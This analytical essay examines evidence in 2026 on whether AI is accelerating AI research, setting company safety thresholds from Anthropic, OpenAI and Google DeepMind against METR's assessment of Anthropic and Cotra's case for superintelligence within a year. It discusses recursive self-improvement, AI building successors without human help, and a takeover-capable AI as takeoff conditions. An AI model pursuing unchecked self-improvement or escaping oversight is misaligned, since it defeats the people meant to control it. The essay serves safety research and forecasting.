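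Many milestones also can't show which side is right, because both expect AI to reach them. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first helps with coding, then takes over parts of research and eventually works alone. Only two clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement, although sixteen interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. Researchers at the leading laboratories mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while several academics saw major obstacles. The sample was not random, and only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, so these proportions may not hold for the whole field.

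Participants most often suggested better coding as a milestone, but most of them already expected it. If believers in a takeoff give a 95% chance that AI will write most of a company's code by some date, and sceptics give 90%, reaching the milestone should move someone who was evenly divided only to 51% in favour of the believers. Yudkowsky objected to Christiano's talk of precursors for a similar reason. He guaranteed that after any fast takeoff people would find earlier systems that "presaged the final system", so finding some wouldn't show that the takeoff had been slow.

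Forecasts about benchmarks have a different problem, because a benchmark can stop being informative before the deadline. When CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, appeared in September 2024, the best system scored about 21.5% on its hardest tasks. By December 2025 the best score was 95.5%, and one of the benchmark's creators declared it solved. A forecast of 95% by 2027 would have come true early without showing whether progress was still accelerating. A forecast of Olympiad gold has the same limit, since it comes true whether the model barely qualifies or can also solve famous research problems.

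Replacing benchmarks with broader wording brings back disputes about what counts. A researcher interviewed by Field and colleagues called this an inherent struggle, because the more concrete a threshold is, the less closely it matches the danger it stands for.

A PhD student in the study suggested a milestone that avoids most of these faults. An AI would have to propose a new approach to post-training (the stage that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant) and show that it works on models with around 30 billion parameters. This would test a step in the loop. It would also divide the two sides better than coding does, because fifteen participants distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and many expected the ideas to be harder. The student also expected AI to find ways to make the initial training of models significantly more efficient within one or two years.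 The deadline for this second milestone would be about September 2027, but the student didn't say how large a gain would count.

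## Reading company thresholds as time-bounded tests

AI companies can directly observe the feedback loop that outsiders have to infer from medals and revenue. The voluntary safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind define named levels of capability, including how much AI-driven acceleration would call for stronger precautions. These thresholds are among the most exact definitions of a speedup in use. No company has set a date for crossing its own, so they are not forecasts, but adding a deadline and an outside judge would turn any of them into a test.

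### Anthropic: twice the fastest earlier pace

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, includes a threshold for automated research and development (R&D). There are two ways to meet it. Anthropic's models might become able to replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Or there might be a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress, which has four conditions:

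1. Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI capabilities as a whole to improve at double the earlier rate.
2. The new rate must be double the fastest that Anthropic had seen over at least three model generations without significant help from AI. It must also be double the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect without that help.
3. Automated research or engineering must plausibly explain much of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more chips.
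4. If the trend continues, even greater acceleration must seem likely.

"Double" here means fitting two years of progress into one. Anthropic gives the example of a baseline year in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold, for a ninefold gain overall. At twice that pace, the gain would be 81-fold in a year. A company whose yearly gain rose from ninefold to eighteenfold would be moving only about 1.3 times as fast.

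The second condition has two baselines because either one alone could mislead. Suppose ideas have become so hard to find that progress without AI would have fallen to half its previous record rate, and AI restores it to that record. AI has then doubled the pace compared with what it would have been, but progress is no faster than before, so the threshold isn't met. Now suppose a huge purchase of chips would have raised the pace to 1.5 times the record by itself, and AI raises it to 2 times. The pace is then double the record but only a third faster than it would have been without AI, so this case doesn't meet the threshold either.

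Anthropic revised the wording in July partly to exclude the first of these cases, reasoning that the slowdown and the help from AI might keep cancelling out. In the July changelog, it explained that the threshold is meant to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement" and had been hard to pin down. Anthropic had introduced a threshold for AI research in October 2024 and split it in March 2025 into automating entry-level research and dramatically speeding up progress. It then rewrote the whole policy in February 2026 and adjusted this threshold in April. On 2 December, Anthropic still listed the July version as current.

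The July revision is sensible for anyone interested in FOOM, which requires progress to speed up. But the timing was awkward, because the new wording took effect a week before the cut-off date for the risk report that would apply it. A company that changes a definition that close to a verdict should publish the verdict under both wordings.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. The Critical level is fully automated AI research, for which the framework has two indicators. The leading indicator is an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists. The lagging indicator is a generation of improvement, such as the step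 from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 (four weeks, for example). OpenAI must be able to sustain this pace for several months.

These levels may not last. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework after its Astra model came close to a critical threshold for cyberattacks.

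Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025 version) also separates speed from automation. AI reaches the acceleration level once developers have used it to make AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate. It reaches the automation level when it can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly the same cost. Anyone relying on the exact terms of either framework should check the latest version.

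The table compares the parts of the three policies that concern speed.

| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI (Critical), April 2025 | Google DeepMind (acceleration), September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Fastest sustained pace without much AI help, and the pace otherwise expected | Pace in 2024 | Historical rates |
| Multiple | 2 | 5 | "Substantially" faster |
| Duration | None set for the faster pace | Several months | None set |
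| Cause | Plausibly, in substantial part, automation | The model | Use of AI in development |
| Role of humans | May take part | None by definition, but the speed measure does not check | May take part |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group | Internal review bodies |

OpenAI's lagging indicator is the company threshold closest to a test of FOOM. At four weeks a generation, four generations take sixteen weeks, so "several months" could be long enough to see whether each generation takes less time than the last. But meeting the indicator doesn't establish full automation. By Amdahl's law, a project can run five times faster while people still do work that used to take up to a fifth of the project's time.

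Anthropic requires three model generations for its baseline but sets no minimum duration for the acceleration itself. It defines the doubled rate as two years of progress in one, which could either require a full year of fast progress or just explain the unit. A laboratory that doubled its old pace for only two months would meet the threshold only under the second reading.

At all three companies, insiders make the decision. Anthropic must get an outside review when a risk report covers a model that crosses the threshold and the public version leaves out important evidence. The reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. They can publish their disagreements but can't overrule the decision.

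### What "or expect" does

Suppose a laboratory's pace doubles on 1 January. If its managers wait for a full year of results to confirm this, the laboratory will have made two years' worth of progress at the old pace under its old safeguards. Benchmark scores also lag, because they reflect research done months earlier. Anthropic allows its threshold to be met on expectation, so it can act before the acceleration appears in its data. That is a good rule for a precaution, because a late alarm could do much more harm than the unnecessary security work caused by a false one.

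This threshold is a poor rule for a test because Anthropic has not specified how likely a doubling must be before the company "expects" one, or how soon it must come. Given the same data, some managers might declare the threshold met when they think a doubling is 30% likely, while others might wait for 70%. The declaration is also a statement about what the company believes, so slow progress afterwards would not show that it was false when made.

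A company can fix this by attaching a forecast to the declaration, with a date, an amount and a probability. If the pace has not doubled by that date, the forecast failed, even if the precautions were reasonable. The company should also record when it first expected the doubling and when it observed it, because the gap between those dates would directly measure warning time. OpenAI's split between leading and lagging indicators makes such a record easier, because readers can check which kind a model has met.

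### From "less than a factor of 2" to "met"

In its first assessment of 2026, in February, Anthropic concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. It relied heavily on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* accepted the conclusion but not the evidence for it. METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of AI greatly accelerating research well before automating all of it.

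The next risk report, in August, covered Anthropic's models as of 15 July and did estimate the acceleration. The models included an internal one that Anthropic did not plan to release, apparently more powerful than its best public model (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). The report found that leading indicators pointed to acceleration "by less than a factor of 2" (quoted in Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026). Anthropic was fairly confident that its models had not caused the speedup of 2025, but believed they had been a key factor in sustaining the faster trend.

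*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the confidential version was less definite. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

METR read that version and published its response, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), on 5 November. The review agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated that Anthropic's own figures implied a factor of 1.97. In the policy's example, that pace gives a 76-fold gain in a year instead of 81-fold, a shortfall of about eleven days of baseline progress. No existing measure of AI capability is precise enough to detect that difference.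 Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by July.

"Less than a factor of 2" was accurate but uninformative, because it covers both 1.2 and 1.97. An estimate with a range would have given the public much more information.

By then Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and the next steps came in its filings with the US securities regulator. Zinner compared the versions:

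- On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened.
- On 2 November, it added that this had already happened in the past. It also disclosed that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
- On 10 November, it declared the threshold met, based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". It distinguished this from what it had observed in current models.

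Other judgements came out between the last two filings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published alongside its review, estimated that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled. The next day, Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) concluded that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and had not seen the unredacted version. On 9 November, Anthropic's technical report on its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, judged that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

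The verdicts of 9 and 10 November are compatible, since one concerns a single model and the other concerns where the company's research is heading. But nobody outside Anthropic can check the second, because the company did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR listed forecasts for future models among the evidence that Anthropic had redacted.

It is also unclear what the declaration commits Anthropic to. At this threshold, the company plans ambitious security research and systematic checks of its models' behaviour. It also plans to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for threats from employees and AI systems. It has not promised to pause, but it would delay development in some circumstances, such as if it had clear evidence that no competitor would soon have a comparable model. That promise applies to "highly capable"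 models, which Anthropic defines as models that cross the threshold, but the November declaration rested on models it had not named. In the filing, Anthropic wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications".

### How far a doubled pace is from FOOM

A laboratory that doubled its pace and then held it there would not be an example of FOOM, because progress would have stopped accelerating. Anthropic's fourth condition, that further acceleration must seem likely, is meant to exclude this case. But this condition is another expectation, and an observed doubling would not confirm it.

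Doubling the pace of AI progress can require tripling the pace of algorithmic progress. Cotra points out that researchers can speed up only part of AI progress, since some of it comes from buying more chips for training. In the policy's example, chips and algorithms each contribute a threefold gain a year, or ninefold together. Two years' progress in one is therefore an 81-fold gain. If chips still contribute only threefold, algorithms must contribute 27-fold, which is normally three years of algorithmic progress.

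Researchers also need computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter about equally, so making labour four times more productive only doubles the pace of discovery, and tripling the pace takes a ninefold gain. She estimates that doubling the overall pace takes a four- to ninefold gain in labour productivity at first, rising to perhaps tenfold as the easier discoveries run out. The next table extends the policy's example to higher speeds, without allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

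| Overall pace | Pace of algorithmic progress | Gain in research labour needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times baseline | 3 times | 9 times |
| 4 times | 7 times | 49 times |
| 5 times | 9 times | 81 times |

These figures depend heavily on the assumed importance of experiments relative to labour. If experiments mattered twice as much as labour, even the first row would require a 27-fold gain. Anthropic's staff reported in October that its best internal model made them about 12 times faster, which is close to Cotra's estimate. But Brinsa notes that the figure came from informal emoji polls, and METR treated it as very loose evidence.

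The step from 2 to 4 is therefore much larger than the step from 1 to 2. AI might make it possible, because software can multiply its own labour in ways a human workforce can't. Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But a laboratory could also cross the threshold on a curve that levels off at 3, and that curve might look the same as the compounding one on the day of the crossing.

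Using two of the thresholds in sequence would help to separate those outcomes. A 24-month limit could start when an outside evaluator finds that AI has actually doubled a laboratory's pace, and the target could be to reach OpenAI's fivefold pace and hold it for six months within that limit. If the pace doubled after every two baseline years of progress, it would pass five times the baseline after eighteen months, leaving the six months needed to show that it lasts. If it levelled off at three times the baseline, the claim would fail, even though the laboratory had met Anthropic's threshold.

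## Measuring acceleration in 2026 and applying the tests

Normally only an AI lab's own staff can see how fast it is progressing. In autumn 2026, METR saw much of what Anthropic's staff see, and its assessment is the best evidence so far on whether AI is speeding up AI research.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's work at Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of two or three full-time employees. The team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the analysis. Brinsa notes that METR did not try the unreleased models itself, so it relied on scores Anthropic supplied for them.

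The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared the rate at which scores rose after October 2025 with the rate between March 2024 and October 2025. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the forum commenter dprkay (2026) estimated the new trend from METR's graph at about 29 points a year, which puts the old trend at roughly 15. The year to October 2026 therefore brought nearly as much progress as two years at the old pace.

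| METR's analysis | Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the same scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement, using all the evidence | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would be no surprise |

The 95% interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because it allows for errors in each model's score but not for the choice of models or the way the index works. An index like this has no natural unit, so its makers have to assume how difficulty is spread across the tests. The farther apart they assume the hardest tests lie, the more points a model gains by passing one more of them. Changing that assumption moves the estimate anywhere from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. Brinsa reports that METR found most of the alternatives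 fit the data about equally well.

METR suggested that the figure of 1.4 may be lower because Anthropic's earlier figures were understated, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Most of the METR team settled on a doubling.

### A jump or a steeper trend

A single large jump can look like faster progress. If the old trend of 15 points a year continued but one unusually good model family added 14 points at once, that year's gain would also be 29 points. The following year's gain would be 15 points if this was a single jump and 29 if the pace had changed lastingly.

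Mythos is the family of Anthropic's largest models, which the company began using internally in early 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone looking only at public models could argue for a jump at Mythos with no other change. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out because they kept improving at the faster rate. Including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

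A mixture of a jump and a steeper slope is harder to exclude. When dprkay redrew the graph with both changes at Mythos, a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fitted the data well. Starting the new slope ten weeks later, to give researchers time to make use of the model, raised the ratio to 1.69. dprkay suspects that the pace is now about double the earlier one but was closer to 1.5 times for much of 2026. If so, the pace has been rising during the year, which would be more worrying than a steady doubling, but the error bars are too wide to tell.

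More frequent releases can also make progress appear to accelerate when it hasn't. Epoch AI guards against this in its work on whether AI has sped up by filling in the days between record-setting models and checking that its conclusions still hold. It then compares eight curves, starting with a constant rate of progress, instead of assuming that the trend has a bend.

### How much of the speedup came from AI

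METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic's computing power was already growing before October 2025, so it could explain the acceleration only if its growth rate had changed, and METR had the records to check this. One unusually large training run could still have caused a jump, since a single model can be bigger than those before and after it while the long-run growth rate stays the same.

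The remaining candidates are new training methods, more or better staff, and AI. METR thought factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Anthropic's staff gave different explanations. One told METR that AI had led people to try far more ideas, because they used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor. A third preferred a non-AI explanation, which Anthropic redacted.

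The 80% is AI's share of the speedup, not of all progress. If the pace is 1.9 times the baseline, the speedup is 0.9, and AI accounts for 0.72 of it. Without AI the pace would be about 1.18, so removing AI would slow Anthropic by about 38%. That is a large effect, but it would not open the window in the invented claim about OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which requires a trial showing that removing AI at least halves the pace.

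OpenAI's history suggests another explanation. After METR's report came out, nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, that OpenAI's scores on the Epoch index had also started rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. These models learn through large-scale reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Nobody credited coding agents at the time, because they were not good enough. Anthropic's scores did not speed up in 2024, but in late 2025 they also began rising about twice as fast. Since each company has sped up once, Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later.

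This is a serious objection because OpenAI's faster trend lasted, which shows that a slope can stay steeper for a year without AI doing the research. METR's answer presumably rests on the evidence it could not publish, but outsiders can apply a test of their own. OpenAI's researchers also use powerful agents, so if AI is now the main cause of the acceleration, OpenAI's scores should bend upwards a second time.

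Looking at companies separately is useful because their total revenue can accelerate even when no single company's revenue does. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives an example. The combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a yearly rate of eightfold in the first part of 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. The total accelerated largely because Anthropic became a bigger part of it.

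### What eight times as much code implies

Anthropic's eightfold rise in code per engineer is much weaker evidence of faster research than a twofold rise in an index. Suppose that code and everything else a researcher does (reading, planning, interpreting results) matter equally, and that AI helps only with the code. Under the Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics, a researcher's output is the product of the square roots of the two. Eight times as much code then makes each researcher √8, or about 2.8, times as productive.

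If experiments matter as much as labour, as Cotra assumes, discoveries then come about 1.7 times as fast (√2.8). If better algorithms account for half of AI progress, and new chips provide the other half at the old rate, overall progress speeds up by about a third.

Each line of code may also be less useful than before. AI tends to write more lines than a person would for the same function, and people ask it for code they would not have bothered to write by hand. If AI uses 1.5 times as many lines, and half of the code is barely useful, the eightfold rise shrinks to about 2.7-fold, and overall progress speeds up by about 14%.

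We can't tell from the code count which figure is closer. If code were useless without a matching amount of other work, a researcher who used to split the day evenly between the two could at most double both, even if writing code took no time. An eightfold rise in code therefore means that extra code can partly replace other work, or that much of it serves little purpose. Anthropic could narrow this down by publishing how its researchers divide their time and how much of the new code they could delete without losing anything.

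### What the redactions prevent readers from checking

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report, and said it was removing details that could help other developers speed up. METR could say where it had relied on hidden evidence but could not show it. Bot Mutiny lists the main gaps as intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

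Those gaps fall where the argument most needs support. Outsiders can question the slope of the published scores, as dprkay and nostalgebraist did, but they can't check why METR put AI's share at 80% instead of 40%, because that depends on how fast algorithms improved and which parts of the work AI sped up. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but outsiders can't check that finding either, because the analysis behind it is redacted.

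METR disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. It also acknowledged that criticising redactions could cost it access to companies in future. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. The 80% is therefore expert testimony rather than a result that others can reproduce, though none of this suggests that METR got the answer wrong. A second evaluator with the same access would add more than another analysis of the public graph.

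### Superintelligence within a year?

Cotra drew the most dramatic conclusion from METR's report. The argument runs as follows:

1. AI has roughly doubled the overall pace of progress at Anthropic.
2. To do that, it must have made researchers about ten times faster, since they depend on experiments and chips as well as on their own labour.
3. As models improve, they will speed researchers up further.
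4. Each speedup brings the next model sooner, so the acceleration compounds.

Cotra compares a tenfold gain to a bubble in which researchers live through ten days for every day outside. She thinks Anthropic probably could not have matched that gain by hiring any number of people. If the acceleration compounds, she writes, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". She presents this as an implication of the trend, not a firm forecast.

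The date depends almost entirely on step 4. Suppose, as in the earlier calculation of warning time, that the pace today is 2 and that ten baseline years of progress remain. The ten-year figure is invented.

| How often the pace doubles | Time to superintelligence |
|---|---|
| After every baseline year of progress | 12 months |
| After every two | 23 months |
| After every four | 39 months |
| Never again | 60 months |

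Only the first row gives a year. So far there has been one doubling, during which Anthropic made about two baseline years of progress. If anything, that is closer to the second row. If the pace rose once in late 2025 and has been flat since, the last row applies.

Cotra's own account gives a reason for caution, because easy discoveries run out sooner when research moves faster. Hiring and new computing power used to make up for this, but neither is growing fast enough to sustain the new pace. AI's help therefore has to keep growing just to hold the pace at 2, and grow even faster to raise it.

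Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two conclusions that are easy to run together. METR's findings persuaded him strongly that AI will automate AI research sooner than he had thought. They persuaded him only moderately that progress would then keep accelerating. He divides the feedback loop into three links:

- *From better models to more research labour.* This link looks much stronger than he had believed, since a moderate gain in capability brought a large gain in labour.
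- *From more labour to more research.* Some economists had argued that extra labour would achieve almost nothing without more chips for experiments. A near doubling of the pace without faster growth in compute counts heavily against that view. But the shortage could still bite later, which Davidson always considered the more plausible version.
- *From more research to better models.* This looks slightly stronger, because some of the recent progress came from reinforcement learning making improvements easier to find.

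Rejecting the first link could strengthen the third. If AI didn't cause the speedup, the natural explanation is that each unit of research now yields more progress. Davidson still thinks an explosion "could go either way". He adds that fully automated research would make progress two to three times faster even without an explosion, and that society couldn't handle that either.

Recent forecasts have also been too cautious, which is a reason not to dismiss Cotra's extrapolation. According to Mowshowitz, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. In January, Cotra predicted that the best model at the end of the year would have a time horizon of about 24 hours on software tasks. By March, a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, up from about five, and she considered her forecast much too low.

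### A test of invention

AI can speed up people's research even if it never has a good idea itself, because a researcher who has one can now test it in an afternoon and test ten more the same week. But the fourth step of Cotra's argument requires compounding to continue after people become the slowest part of the process. If AI can't replace their ideas, Amdahl's law limits how far the pace can rise.

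An evaluator could test this directly by picking a training method that researchers found recently and the model has never seen. The evaluator would give the model a fixed budget for experiments and ask it to invent an equally good method. The model's score would be the share of the human method's gain that its own method achieved.

A single method would be a small sample, though, and each discovery could serve as a test only until it entered the training data, so evaluators would need a steady supply of unpublished discoveries.

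### Why stronger models are harder to measure

METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), warns that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. One cause is that the tests have become too easy for the models. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon as 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than twelve times the bottom, which amounts to over 14 months of progress if horizons double every four months. An interval that wide is nearly useless for detecting a change of pace within a year.

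Long tasks are scarce and expensive. METR has to pay skilled people to spend days on each one or guess how long they would take. When a model fails only a few of the tasks, small decisions in the analysis can noticeably change its estimated horizon. METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake in March, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% but changed older models' results less. An error like that distorts the most recent part of the trend, where people look for acceleration.

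Time horizon is an uneven measure of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any more difficult for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. A model family improving at a steady rate would move quickly through the first range and then appear to slow down.

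METR's update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse when the work called for judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Work like this is closer to what research requires, but it has to be graded by experts rather than a computer, and experts are slow, few in number and likely to disagree.

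Experiments on people also have problems. In early 2025 METR found that experienced developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. A later version of the study was meant to show how much that had changed, but METR (2026) concluded that the new data were "only very weak evidence" for the size of any speedup. It still thought developers were probably faster with AI by then. It had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which affected who took part, and it could not reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once. A trial that removes AI from some research teams would have the same timing problem, so it should compare what the teams achieve by a fixed date instead of timing each task.

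### The score in December 2026

The table applies the rules from earlier sections to the evidence available on 5 December 2026. The last column lists observations that could be made by the end of 2028.

| Condition | Rule | Entry | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Five baseline years of progress within twelve months | Not met | An outside evaluator finds that much progress at any leading laboratory |
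| Sustained | The pace rises over at least four model generations, after adjusting for staff and computing power | Undecided | Met after four generations of rising pace; not met if the pace falls for two in a row |
| Caused by AI | AI accounts for most of the speedup | Undecided, leaning towards met | A controlled trial shows how much research slows without AI |
| Without humans | AI builds two successive generations of better models with no human help | Not met | A supervised test in which it does so |
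| Without warning | Less than three months between the first public report of a doubled pace and an AI that can take over a well-defended network unaided | Undecided | Not met if no such AI exists by 5 February 2027 |

The entry for speed is the most secure, because even METR's highest alternative estimate, 2.9, is far below the threshold of five. A threshold of two would give a less certain answer. The main interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so it is unclear whether Anthropic has doubled its pace.

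Anthropic's scores over the next year should give a good indication of whether the acceleration will last. If AECI rises by about 29 points between October 2026 and October 2027, the pace has held steady at twice the baseline, which is fast progress but not FOOM. A rise of about 15 would suggest that 2026 was a one-time jump. A rise of 45 or more would mean that the pace had climbed to at least three times the baseline, and Cotra's compounding would look much more likely. This assumes that the index can still register further gains, and METR has warned that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated. The earlier calculation by Cunningham and colleagues also supports a verdict of "undecided". It found a productivity gain of about 9% per index point, short of the 15% needed for self-sustaining acceleration, but it came before most of the evidence from the autumn.

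Even a modest effect in the trial could show that AI is the main cause. At a pace of 1.9, AI accounts for more than half of the speedup if removing it slows research by more than about 24%. A smaller slowdown would favour nostalgebraist's explanation or one based on hiring.

The condition on human involvement is further from being met. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, though researchers described "signs of life". A test of invention would be a good way to look for early evidence that those signs are turning into a working system. A model that matched a human training method it had not seen would remove one of the main reasons for thinking the condition is far from being met, though it would not meet the condition.

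The time limit for the last condition began running on 5 November 2026, when METR's report gave the public the first outside estimate that the pace had doubled. If nothing happens by February, a takeoff could still follow, but this rule would no longer count it as one without warning. The entry would have to change again if a laboratory turned out to have already had such a system and kept it secret.
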